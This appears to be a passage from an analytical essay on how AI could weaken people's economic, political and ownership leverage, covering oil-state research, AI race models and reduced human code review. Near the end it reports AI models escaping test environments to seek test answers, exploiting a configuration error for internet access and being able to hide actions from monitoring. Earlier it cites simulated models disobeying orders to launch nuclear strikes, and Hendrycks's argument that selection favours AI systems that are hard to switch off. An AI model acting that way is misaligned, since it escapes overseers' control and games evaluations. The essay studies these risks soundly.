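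The bubble reply is therefore a much stronger reason to think that a closed loop might never form than to think that one would collapse. Investors would have to keep paying for years before the loop was complete, and several crashes could happen in that time.

### What the economic figures can show

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP) in the United States, according to figures from 2024 or earlier that Kulveit and colleagues cite. The labour share of GDP is about 60% and has stayed near that level for more than a century. Even if workers spent everything they earned, at least one dollar in seven of consumer spending would have to come from other sources, such as profits, benefits or borrowing.

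The economy these numbers measure still runs on people. They are a baseline for judging later changes, but AI could have replaced many workers in particular jobs without moving either number much. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite more recent layoffs. More than 100,000 technology workers lost their jobs in 2025, and employers blamed AI in over half of cases. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, also citing AI. Companies may have their own motives for blaming AI, and the layoff figures don't show what happened to the workers afterwards.

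A falling labour share wouldn't be enough to show decoupling. In Korinek and Suh's model of an automated economy, the labour share falls to zero while people consume 44% of a fast-growing output. Consumer spending as a share of output is a better guide, but it can fall simply because people are saving more. It would be more worrying if the amount people consume fell while investment kept growing, though this can also happen when a country arms for war.

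Investment in AI can raise growth before anyone benefits from it. If firms spent 1% of GDP on data centres one year and 2% the next, the increase would add about one percentage point to growth, less any increase in spending on imported chips. This would show that spending on machines can be a large source of demand for a while, but not that it would continue if companies stopped expecting to sell to people.

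Investing a larger share of output doesn't guarantee growth, because some investment only replaces worn-out equipment. In *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), for example, when the measure of automation rises from zero to a quarter, consumption falls from 89% of output to 74%, replacement investment rises from 11% to 22%, and total output falls by about 12%.

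Data centres' electricity use shows how much power goes to machines, but not who benefits. The same data centre might be used to recommend films in the evening and to design chips for another data centre overnight. Electricity use may also stay low because grid connections are slow to arrive. Researchers could use these figures to study whether growth is decoupling from people only if they also knew who pays for the computing, who pays those customers, and how often that chain of payments ends with a person.

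### Chips, power, mines and robots

Critch and Tsimerman imagine robots that can do almost any human job by 2027, and company fleets that by 2029 mine and manufacture enough to keep producing more robots. They offer this as a possible story and don't explain how the mines or factories would work. The schedule has already slipped. In the story, AI companies automate most of their own research in 2025, but people were still supplying the main ideas in 2026.

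People still build and repair the equipment in every industry such a fleet would need. Chips are probably the hardest to make without people. Korinek and Suh think chips and chipmaking equipment are the likely short-term bottleneck. Chip factories already move and process silicon largely by machine, but they rely on many specialised suppliers and on engineers who work out why a batch has failed. Chip progress has also slowed. Thompson and colleagues report that microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year from 1994 to 2003 but by only 4% a year from 2015 to 2018. The parallel chips used for AI kept improving for longer, though they face the same physical limits. Slower progress would reduce a loop's growth rate without making the loop depend on people.

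Power and mining look closer to running without people, at least in routine operation. A solar panel needs little attention once it is running, and some mines use driverless trucks. Crews still string power lines, replace transformers and free trucks stuck in mud. These jobs are hard to automate because each one is a little different. Korinek and Suh note that walking on two legs over uneven ground takes a lot of computation, even though it feels easy to people.

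Robotics therefore matters more than the other three. A robot that could carry out unfamiliar repairs would remove much of the need for people in mines, power stations and chip factories, but only if it were cheap. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that people will remain cheaper for decades at many visual tasks computers can already do, even if the cost of automation halves every year. That seems too cautious for a period of fast progress in AI, but a technology can still be shown to work long before it makes financial sense to use it.

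The loop could grow a great deal even if it still needed some human workers. If machines took over 99% of the work behind each tonne of steel, the same number of people could support a hundred times as much steel. Growing at 41.4% a year, the robot economy would reach that limit in about 13 years. The remaining workers might then be able to stop everything by striking, but only if few other people could do their jobs.

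A trial could settle whether an economy can grow without people. A group of producers would start with ore, sunlight and a stock of machines, and people would stop working for it, buying from it and funding it. To pass, the group would have to keep expanding for longer than its chips and robots last, because a large store of spare parts could hide a missing supplier for years. National accounts would record the new robots as ordinary investment whether or not people had helped make them, so somebody would have to trace where every part came from. If the group stopped growing, the part it had run out of would show where people were still needed.

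## Does a state that needs little from its citizens stop serving them?

Any closed production loop would have to be located in some country, whose government could tax it. With enough machines to tax, the government might need very little from its citizens. No state has yet relied on revenue from such machines, but several have relied on revenue from oil, and political scientists have argued for decades about how that affected them.

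### Why rulers began to listen

Charles Tilly argued that states became responsive because rulers needed money and soldiers for their wars, and people who could supply these could ask for something in return. Ross recounts in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) how Tilly and other scholars applied this argument to early modern England and France, where people demanded a say in government when their rulers tried to raise taxes.

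The same need can influence rulers who face no elections. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan as autocracies that had to invest in schools and the rule of law to develop, and that became democracies two generations later. But taxes don't always lead to representation. John Waterbury, a scholar of the Middle East whom Ross quotes, found that heavy taxes there had caused revolts without creating pressure for democracy.

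If taxing people gives them influence, a state that doesn't need their taxes should be able to ignore them. A rentier state is funded mainly by income, such as oil revenue, that doesn't depend on taxing its citizens' work. Hossein Mahdavy gave the term roughly this meaning in 1970, in a study of Iran. Hazem Beblawi, who edited a book on the subject with Giacomo Luciani in 1987, narrowed the definition to states where the income comes from abroad, the government receives it directly, and only a few people help to produce it. A country that exports wheat wouldn't qualify, because farming employs many people and most of the money goes to private sellers.

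Ross collects several explanations of how oil money might keep a government in power. The government can keep taxes low, so people have less reason to ask how it spends them. It can spend heavily on jobs and favours, stop independent business groups and associations from forming, and pay for more police and soldiers. Growth from oil may also give few people the education and specialised jobs that help them organise and bargain with those in power. If AI took over specialised jobs, it could weaken people's bargaining power in countries where they have long had it.

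### A tax base without workers

Most governments are far from being rentier states. In the average OECD country, roughly half of tax revenue comes from personal income taxes and social security contributions, which mostly come out of pay. Corporate taxes bring in about a quarter as much.

Suppose an economy produces $1,000 billion a year and pays 60% of it as wages. The government takes 30% of wages and 15% of profits, so it collects $180 billion from work and $60 billion from profits. Now suppose AI cuts the labour share to 20%:

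| | Revenue from work | Revenue from profits | Total | Share from work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $180bn | $60bn | $240bn | 75% |
| Labour share falls, output unchanged | $60bn | $120bn | $180bn | 33% |
| Labour share falls, output doubles | $120bn | $240bn | $360bn | 33% |

If output doubles, the government collects more revenue without changing any tax rate, and it depends much less on people's work. If output stays the same, the government loses a quarter of its revenue and has to raise the tax on profits to 22.5% to make up the loss. It would then have to collect more from AI companies just as it was coming to depend on them.

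The government's incentive to serve its citizens depends on how much it would lose by neglecting them. At a 30% tax rate, a training course that raises a nurse's pay by $3,000 a year earns the government $900 a year, but it would earn the government nothing if a machine did the nursing.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest progressive taxes on AI revenue, partly to pay for keeping people involved in important industries. But people who live on state payments no longer fund the government, so redistribution could protect their incomes while leaving them with less influence over the government.

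### What oil did to democracy

Ross tested the claim about oil on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He examined whether a country's oil exports, as a share of its economy, predicted its democracy score five years later on a scale from 0 to 10. He controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership and the country's earlier score. A state as reliant on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria was in 1995 would score about 1.5 points lower because of its oil. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but agricultural exports didn't, as rentier theory predicts.

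Oil did more damage in poor countries. Ross imagined a country of 20 million people that discovers a field producing $10 billion of oil a year. His model predicted a fall of 0.93 points if average income was $800 a year before the discovery, but only 0.16 points if it was $8,000. The countries most likely to earn a lot from AI are already rich, so if the comparison holds, the damage there may be smaller.

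Ross also tested whether taxation helps explain oil's effect on democracy. States that raised more of their revenue from taxes tended to be more democratic, and including this in the model reduced the apparent effect of oil by 17%, so taxation may account for about a sixth of it. The link between taxes and democracy weakened when Ross used tax figures from two or three years earlier instead of one, so people seem to respond to a tax rise quickly or not at all.

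This result is also hard to apply to AI because Ross counted taxes on company profits together with taxes on income and sales. A state that raised all its revenue by taxing AI companies would look like a heavily taxed democracy by this measure, even if its citizens paid no tax.

The evidence on repression was weaker. Oil states spent more on their armed forces, and this explained about 6% of the apparent effect of oil. But they didn't have more military personnel, which would make sense if they spent the money on equipment or higher pay.

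The study's biggest weakness is in a footnote. When Ross compared each country with itself over time, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. This comparison removes lasting differences between countries, such as their colonial history, so oil states might be less democratic for some older reason unrelated to oil.

### When governments took over the oil

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo pursued this objection in 2011 with data going back as far as 1800. They tracked individual countries over time and found no sign that oil made them less democratic. They also examined 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. As resource income rose, democracy seemed to fall in eight of them and rise in 19, while the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

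Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used the same data to argue that the effect began only around 1980. It couldn't have appeared in much of the earlier period, because no country produced as much as $100 of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Even then, a few foreign companies took most of the profits from oil in developing countries. In the 1970s governments seized the companies' assets or demanded better contracts. By one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, these seizures raised governments' share of oil profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

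From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate, about 1.7% a year. From 1981 to 2002, the rate was 3.7% for countries without oil and 1.56% for countries with it. Over 22 years, those rates would give a country without oil a 56% chance of becoming a democracy, compared with 29% for one with oil. Among countries with more than $500 of oil income per person, the yearly rate was 0.74%.

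Andersen and Ross also criticise Haber and Menaldo for drawing conclusions from resource-rich countries alone. Oil states became more democratic after the 1970s, but other states did so faster, so the oil states' progress doesn't show that oil did them no harm.

Andersen and Ross still find the effect after 1980 when they compare each country with itself over time, but its size depends on when they assume it began. A rise of about $2,600 in oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by one point out of 100 if the effect began in 1980, or by 4.7 points if it began in 1984. They estimate that oil explains about 3% of the changes in democracy within oil-producing countries after 1984, so other things mattered much more.

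They think the money helped autocrats resist the wave of democratisation in the 1980s and 1990s, but admit that they can't prove it without better data on nationalisation. Political Violence at a Glance's *Was the End of the Cold War the Beginning of the Oil Curse?* (2018) raises the end of the Cold War as another possible explanation for the timing, and points out that research on oil has mostly ignored international influences, including the behaviour of major powers. But the two groups of countries began to move apart around 1980, almost a decade before the Cold War ended.

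Later work hasn't settled the argument. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined the results of earlier studies and found a negative link between oil and democracy. The link was too large to dismiss, but it varied between regions and with countries' institutions. In Latin America it may even be positive. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports Thad Dunning's finding that Latin American dictatorships were more likely to become democracies if they had oil.

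The evidence seems to support a modest effect since about 1980, mostly in countries that were already authoritarian. That gives some support to the worry about AI, but it falls well short of showing that states generally stop answering to people they don't need.

### Norway and Kuwait

Norway had elections, independent courts and a working tax system before it found oil. Ross notes that large oil discoveries had no noticeable antidemocratic effect there, or in Britain or the United States. Kuwait's ruling family had depended on the merchants for money, and Ross cites Jill Crystal's finding that oil made the government less accountable to them.

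Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, describe the view that resource wealth stabilises whatever kind of government a country already has, which fits both Norway and Kuwait. Norway's elected politicians could use the money to keep voters happy, while Kuwait's rulers could use it to avoid needing voters. If AI money works the same way, its effect will depend heavily on whether a country has strong democratic institutions when the money arrives.

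But Norway also depended less on fuel exports, which were about 13% of its economy in 1995, compared with 46% of Kuwait's. Oil provides only about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue, by the figures Drago and Laine use. The government also still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse and serve in the army. So Norway shows that a country can remain a democracy while receiving a great deal of oil money, but not what would happen if its government no longer needed its citizens.

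Kuwait also shows that democracy scores don't fully measure whether a state serves its people. The Gulf monarchies give their citizens many benefits but little say in government. Ross cites research suggesting that Saudi Arabia's spending programmes helped reduce pressure for democracy. People in such a state may live comfortably, but they have few ways to object if it cuts their benefits.

### How far does the comparison with oil go?

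The Saudi example suggests that the studies of oil could understate the danger from AI. A government has a reason to buy off its citizens only if they could cause trouble. Oil states still need people to guard the palace, run the ministries and keep the wells working. If AI could do those jobs, the government would have less reason to keep anyone content. Oil states also need foreign buyers, who can impose sanctions or find another supplier, while a state with a closed production loop might not need buyers at all.

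In other ways, the comparison with oil states could overstate the danger. Unlike an oilfield, an AI company can move abroad or lobby the government, so a government that depends on one may have to bargain with it, much as earlier rulers bargained with taxpayers. But that would give power to the company's owners, and other citizens would benefit only if the owners wanted the same things.

The history of nationalisation suggests that who receives the money matters a great deal. Oil had no clear effect on democracy while foreign companies kept most of the profits, and the effect appeared after governments gained control of those profits. If companies keep the profits from AI, a rentier state might therefore never form, and the government could instead end up poor and dependent on the companies. A country with no AI industry of its own could lose its wage taxes as foreign software replaced its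 workers, and get little in return.

### Soldiers, judges and officials

Governments depend on people to enforce decisions as well as to pay for them. In Georgia, after mass protests over a disputed election in 2003, the Supreme Court annulled the results and the country scheduled new elections. Political Violence at a Glance credits the protests and the country's checks and balances with preventing a former Soviet-era elite from consolidating personal rule. Both checks depended on people: judges willing to rule against the winners, and protesters whom someone would have had to remove by force.

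Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to replace many of these people because machines would be cheaper, faster and easier to control. If the government could control them, AI systems wouldn't take bribes, build their own power bases or refuse orders on principle, as human officials can. The results might look good at first, as crime and petty corruption could fall and people might get benefits decisions in seconds.

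AI already helps people draft contracts and analyse legal documents. If it also drafted legislation and advised judges, laws could become so complicated that citizens couldn't understand them without an AI system of their own. Politicians might still vote on every law but rely on AI to explain the existing law to them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that even the people reviewing these systems would need AI to do it. Citizens wouldn't necessarily be worse off, since few can understand a tax code today and a good AI adviser might help them challenge a decision, provided somebody had the power to overturn it.

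Human discretion has also prevented mistakes. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning false and reported it as a false alarm. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the satellite sensors. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, ask whether a military AI system could ever be allowed to disobey in this way. But Petrov was correcting a sensor error that a better sensor might have avoided, so his case is less useful as evidence that soldiers will protect citizens from their own government.

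Some experiments cast doubt on the assumption that machines would be more obedient than soldiers. Fujimoto and Benz describe simulations in which five language models acted as national leaders, and all five escalated conflicts. In other simulations, with 12 later models, some disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes. Newer systems have since replaced many of these models, and simulations may be a poor guide to how they would behave in a real army. But a ruler who couldn't trust his machines would still need people to watch them, and those people could refuse to cooperate.

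Announcements of military AI are much easier to find than proof that it has replaced anyone. In 2022 the Pentagon published a strategy for connecting its forces and using AI to sort incoming information, so that commanders could decide faster. The strategy includes plans to connect nuclear command systems. In 2025 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, recommended that the Pentagon develop a framework to guide investments and measure progress in a version of this project that includes allies. This suggests the Pentagon didn't yet have a good way to tell how much progress it had made.

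Defence contractors sell software that assigns tasks to drones and proposes how to attack targets, and several have formed partnerships with leading AI companies. Fujimoto and Benz predict that the AI companies' models will probably become part of military tools. The Pentagon's plan leaves a human commander in charge. Faster information might make that commander more powerful, but the government would still need soldiers.

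### When rivals reward neglect

In Tilly's account, rivalry between states helped ordinary people because rulers needed them to win wars. AI could reverse this effect. Suppose every dollar a government spends on schools eventually brings in $1.30 in taxes, and every dollar spent on ports brings in $1.20. A government that fears its neighbour then has a good reason to build schools. If AI takes the jobs that the pupils would have done, schools might bring in only 20 cents per dollar, while a data centre brings in $1.50, so a government with the same fear would have a good reason to build the data centre instead.

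The government could make this choice without disliking its citizens. It might believe, perhaps correctly, that it can protect them only by keeping up with its rival. Fujimoto and Benz expect military leaders to conclude that AI systems should replace human operators because the systems are faster and possibly cheaper. They write that, from a national security perspective, refusing to adopt better systems "may appear irresponsible".

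A very rich state could probably look after its citizens and still keep up with a rival, like the firm that paid out 1% of its earnings. It might find it harder to let elected politicians review its military decisions if the rival made such decisions in seconds, because the review would take up time rather than money.

Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each country might insist that its enemies keep people in control of their weapons, because it would have more to fear from machines that pursued military goals without compassion. Two rivals could therefore both benefit from an agreement to keep human soldiers, even if neither trusted the other's.

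It would be hard to check that they had done so. Under a nuclear treaty, inspectors could measure the neutrons a missile gave off to tell whether it was a banned type or a permitted one that looked identical. Inspectors have no comparable way to verify what an AI model will do, and a country could change its software after they left. Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that politics may also prevent an agreement. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

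### How would anyone know?

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how complicated laws become, how much governments use AI in courts, policymaking and security, and whether elections and other democratic procedures still affect what governments do. Complicated laws would be weak evidence, because countries had many of them before AI. Heavy use of AI could also mean that a government was serving people better. It would be more useful to measure whether elections still change policy, but researchers would need to separate the effect of AI from the ordinary reasons politicians break promises.

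The studies of oil suggest how to test this. Researchers could compare states whose revenue had moved from wages to AI profits with similar states where it hadn't, and see whether the first group cut services or restricted rights afterwards. They would need to wait several years, because Andersen and Ross found that oil's effect on democracy was almost five times as large over five years as over one.

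It would also be informative if a state lost its AI revenue, had to tax its citizens again and then gave them more say. Its culture or older history could not easily explain that change. Ross cites research on Jordan, where foreign aid and money sent home by workers abroad fell in the 1980s and pressure for political representation grew.

The strongest evidence of decoupling would be a state that grew richer and more powerful for years while its people's health, schooling and legal rights got worse, and lost neither revenue nor control as a result. A war or a bad government could produce something similar for a while, so it would also help to know what happened when teachers, officials or police officers stopped work. A state that could carry on without them would have much less reason to give in to their demands. If it gave in anyway, that would suggest that voters, courts or its leaders'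 own values still mattered after the state stopped needing people's work.

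## Can owners keep control when competition rewards letting go?

The law gives shareholders control of a company whether or not they are useful to it, so their position looks safer than that of citizens whose taxes a state no longer needs. But most shareholders in large companies use little of this control today, and competition could give them reasons to use even less.

### What shareholders can do

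Shareholders elect the board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. Directors have fiduciary duties, meaning legal duties to act loyally and with reasonable care, and shareholders can sue directors who break them. Shareholders can also sell their shares. If enough do, the share price falls and someone may buy the company and replace its managers. For example, if bad management has pushed a company's shares down to $60 and they would be worth $100 under good management, a buyer who pays $75 and fixes the problems gains $25 a share.

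In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued that shareholders had lost much of their control over large American companies. So many people held shares that none of them owned enough to direct the managers. Berle and Means called this the separation of ownership and control. Suppose a woman owns 0.01% of a $10 billion company, a stake worth $1 million. If the managers waste $50 million, she loses $5,000. It might cost her $20,000 to find the waste and organise other shareholders against it, so she has no reason to try.

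Funds now hold many shares on savers' behalf, and some funds don't choose what they buy. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that when the index company MSCI added the AI developer Anthropic to its global share indexes in November 2026, funds that track those indexes had to buy the stock. Their managers' opinions of Anthropic's plans made no difference. Some founders also keep shares with extra votes, so other shareholders can't remove them.

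AI could make owners stronger. If an AI system could read a company's accounts for $50, the woman with the $1 million holding might check them every month. But she would still see only what the company disclosed and need other shareholders to vote with her.

A bigger problem is that shareholders' powers protect the share price much better than they protect human oversight. Suppose a board reviews its AI chief executive's decisions every week, and the delays reduce the value of the company by $5 a share. A buyer could profit by taking over the company and abolishing the review. The boards in Critch's story gave up their meetings to keep up with competitors, but a takeover could end the meetings even if the directors objected. The shareholders would get a good price for their shares, but the new owners' profits would depend on the AI staying loyal when nobody reviewed its work.

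### Companies without ordinary owners

Some successful companies have no ordinary owner in charge. In Denmark, charitable foundations control the brewer Carlsberg and the drug company Novo Nordisk, though both also have outside shareholders. Nobody owns the foundations. Each has a board that follows a charter and gives money to purposes such as scientific research. The success of these companies suggests that a company can stay disciplined without a controlling owner who has a personal stake.

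Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and his colleagues have found that Danish companies owned by foundations change their managers less often and borrow less than other companies, and tend to survive longer and keep their employees longer. Some of this may be because founders are more likely to endow a foundation with a business that is already doing well. Surviving longer also doesn't mean growing faster, and growth is what would let one kind of company crowd out another.

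This evidence makes a company with no human owner easier to imagine, because it suggests that companies don't need the discipline of ordinary shareholders. But people sit on the foundations' boards, and they can act when they dislike what a company is doing. In 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced much of Novo Nordisk's board after the company lost ground to an American competitor. A foundation whose board approved whatever an AI system proposed would not provide this human check.

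Owners can also keep control more easily if their company can pay for its own growth. A brewery can fund its expansion from beer sales without changing its charter. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that was supposed to benefit humanity without needing to make money. By 2019 it needed investors' capital to buy enough computing power to keep up with better-funded competitors, so it set up a structure that could pay them a limited profit.

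### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of how competition puts cautious teams at a disadvantage. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number *e* measures enmity, so at *e* = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

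Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount *ε* changes two things:

1. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*.
2. If it wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*, a disaster is more likely by *ε*. This costs it *ε*/*n*.

Teams keep reducing safety until the gain equals the loss, which happens at

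*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If this is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. The table shows the chance of disaster when *μ* = 1, calculated from the model's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

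In these examples, more teams and more enmity make a disaster more likely. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that a disaster is least likely when no team knows any team's capability, even its own. A leading team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to take more risk. But when enmity is 0.5, a disaster is less likely if teams know everyone's capabilities than if they know only their own. A larger *μ* makes a disaster less likely because skill then matters more and a team gains less by taking risks.

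The model assumes that one team wins everything and that each team chooses its level of safety only once. Most businesses don't compete this way. A café that skips a hygiene inspection doesn't win all the town's customers, and it can resume inspections the next month. AI development may be closer to the model, but AI developers have kept overtaking one another, and none has won permanently.

### When would competitors slow down?

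*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about their profits. Each can change its speed at any time, anywhere from a pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits.

For example, suppose a firm's profits grow by 30% a year if it races, less 20 percentage points if its rival races too. Moving at half speed halves each effect. If both race, their profits grow by 10% a year. If both move at half speed, which is as fast as safety research, their profits grow by 5% and there is no risk. With future profits discounted at 15% a year, slowing down together is worth

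1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10

times a firm's current yearly profit. If racing carries a constant disaster risk *λ* each year, racing together is worth

1/(0.15 − 0.10 + *λ*)

times its current profit. This is about 14.3 if the risk is 2% a year and about 6.7 if it is 10%. The two are equal at 5%, so if the risk is higher than that, both firms would earn more by slowing down together.

Firms might race anyway. If one firm speeds up alone, its profits grow by 20% a year and its rival's shrink by 5% until the rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the risk is low, and only slowing down is stable when it is high. In between, either can last, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety research and more patient firms make slowing down more likely, but even very fast safety research doesn't rule out a race.

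In the model, competing firms that care only about money can still show restraint, but only to avoid a disaster that would hurt the firms themselves. They would have no reason to slow down to prevent people who own no shares from gradually losing influence, because that wouldn't end any firm's profits.

The two models also disagree about secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes slowing down harder to sustain, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues find that complete ignorance is safest, but the teams in their model can't respond to what they learn. AI developers release new systems every few months and can watch what the others do, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably the better guide.

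*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates three reasons to race. Firms value early profits more than later ones, ignore harm to others, and want to beat their rivals. An agreement to slow down would mainly address the third reason. Making firms pay for the harm they cause would address the second, though probably not for a disaster too large for any firm to pay for.

### Selection without a winner

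The argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies even if the race never ends. Natural selection requires only three conditions: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Hendrycks thinks AI systems will meet all three, because companies will use many different systems, build new ones from old ones and copy those that work best.

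He expects people to check the output of AI systems carefully at first. After months or years without finding a mistake, companies will remove the checks "in the name of efficiency". They will then give the systems vaguer tasks, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. He expects companies that refuse to do this to lose to their competitors.

Hendrycks also expects selection to favour AI systems that are selfish, meaning that they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. For example, a system told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, and a system that is hard to switch off will tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off. Even if some developers build systems that put people first, he expects less scrupulous systems to outcompete them. Biological evolution takes thousands of years to change a species noticeably,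 but AI systems could go through many generations in a day.

The three conditions show that selection will happen, but not what it will favour. Suppose companies start with equal numbers of two kinds of AI purchasing agent. One asks a person to approve large orders, and its numbers grow by 10% a year. The other doesn't ask and closes deals sooner, so its numbers grow by 20%. After ten years the second kind makes up about 70% of the agents. But if fraud and lawsuits force companies to scrap a tenth of the unsupervised agents each year, their numbers grow by only 8%, and the agents that ask for approval slowly come to dominate.

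One of Hendrycks's own examples suggests that selection can work in people's favour. Internet Explorer lost its dominance of the web even though Microsoft stopped users from removing it. People found it slow and insecure and switched to browsers like Chrome. The better product spread because the people who used browsers also chose them. His argument is much stronger where AI systems choose which other AI systems to deal with, as in Critch's production web, or where customers can't see what a company has stopped checking.

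Competition is also weaker in practice than the argument implies. The economist Chad Syverson found that within a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant near the top of the productivity ranking makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom. Inefficient firms can survive for a long time because customers know them or the nearest competitor is far away. A firm that lost 5% of its output to human review might hardly notice. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* also acknowledges that some industries have competed to raise their standards.

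However, these gaps are between firms run by people, which take years to hire staff and open new sites. An automated competitor that could copy its managers might expand much faster. To survive, the inefficient firms would then need some protection that a faster rival couldn't overcome, such as a licence or customers who insist on dealing with a person.

### More code than people can read

At one software company, the work that needed checking grew much faster than the number of people checking it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reads before it goes in.

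The developers reached the goal after ten months. The average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%.

These figures imply that people did more reviewing than before but covered a smaller share of the work. For every 100 pull requests at the start, people reviewed 89. By the end there were 310, and people reviewed about 211. The number that nobody reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. To cover all 310, people would have had to do nearly 50% more reviewing. Many of the reviews also became less thorough, as the share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

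The company used software to close most of the gap. The share of pull requests reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%, and late in the study the company began letting AI approve some of them automatically. This looks a lot like the first steps of Hendrycks's story, although people still set the goals and could have changed the rules.

Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of code changes than before, and fixes didn't become more common after AI-written changes. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures can miss defects that appear later and code that becomes harder to maintain. A manager who saw only these figures would have little reason to bring back human review, even if dropping it had caused damage that hadn't shown up yet.

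The study doesn't show how much of the gain came from reducing human review. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to approval, so human review was probably slowing things down. But He and colleagues attribute the gain to developers using AI more, and their main estimate is that AI raised output to about 1.5 times its previous level. The increase was clear in newer parts of the code but too small to be sure of in older parts. The company gave developers AI tools without usage limits, so other firms may gain less.

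The study also does not show that the company overtook its rivals. It measures how much code the company produced, which can double without winning any new customers. To test Hendrycks's claim directly, researchers would need to compare similar firms that removed approval steps at different times and track their sales, costs and mistakes for several years.

Surveys show that AI use is widespread, but not how much control people have handed over. In a 2026 survey, more than 70% of developers said they used AI every day, and a 2025 Google report put adoption at 90% (both cited by He and colleagues). A developer who asks an AI system for suggestions all day but approves every change herself would count in both figures. Surveys of firms would be more useful if they asked which decisions AI agents can make without approval and how often a person overrules them.

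### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI developers compete about as fiercely as any companies, so they are a good test of whether restraint can survive competition. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause development if its safeguards weren't good enough. Armstrong and colleagues would predict this. Later that year, though, both Anthropic and OpenAI paused or postponed some of their training.

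OpenAI paused some of its training after security failures. In July, its models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, apparently to look for answers to the test. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it planned to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

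In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found ways out, which OpenAI says it has closed.

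Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. One weakness would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected safeguards on its public products, but the groups hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

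On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had moved the main training of its next model from November to January to improve the model's safeguards. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) describes the delay, which didn't follow an incident, as preventive and says Anthropic may extend it. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) says the company has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security. Smaller experiments continued, which will make up for part of the lost time.

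### What did the pauses cost?

Anthropic's share prospectus, filed in October, warned that safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors' and reduce its revenue. Amodei has said that holding back its Mythos model from February to June probably used up much of a several-month lead. He has an interest in making Anthropic look responsible, but a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences. For this reason, Tech Trenches, which is very sceptical of the latest delay, accepts that Anthropic did postpone something.

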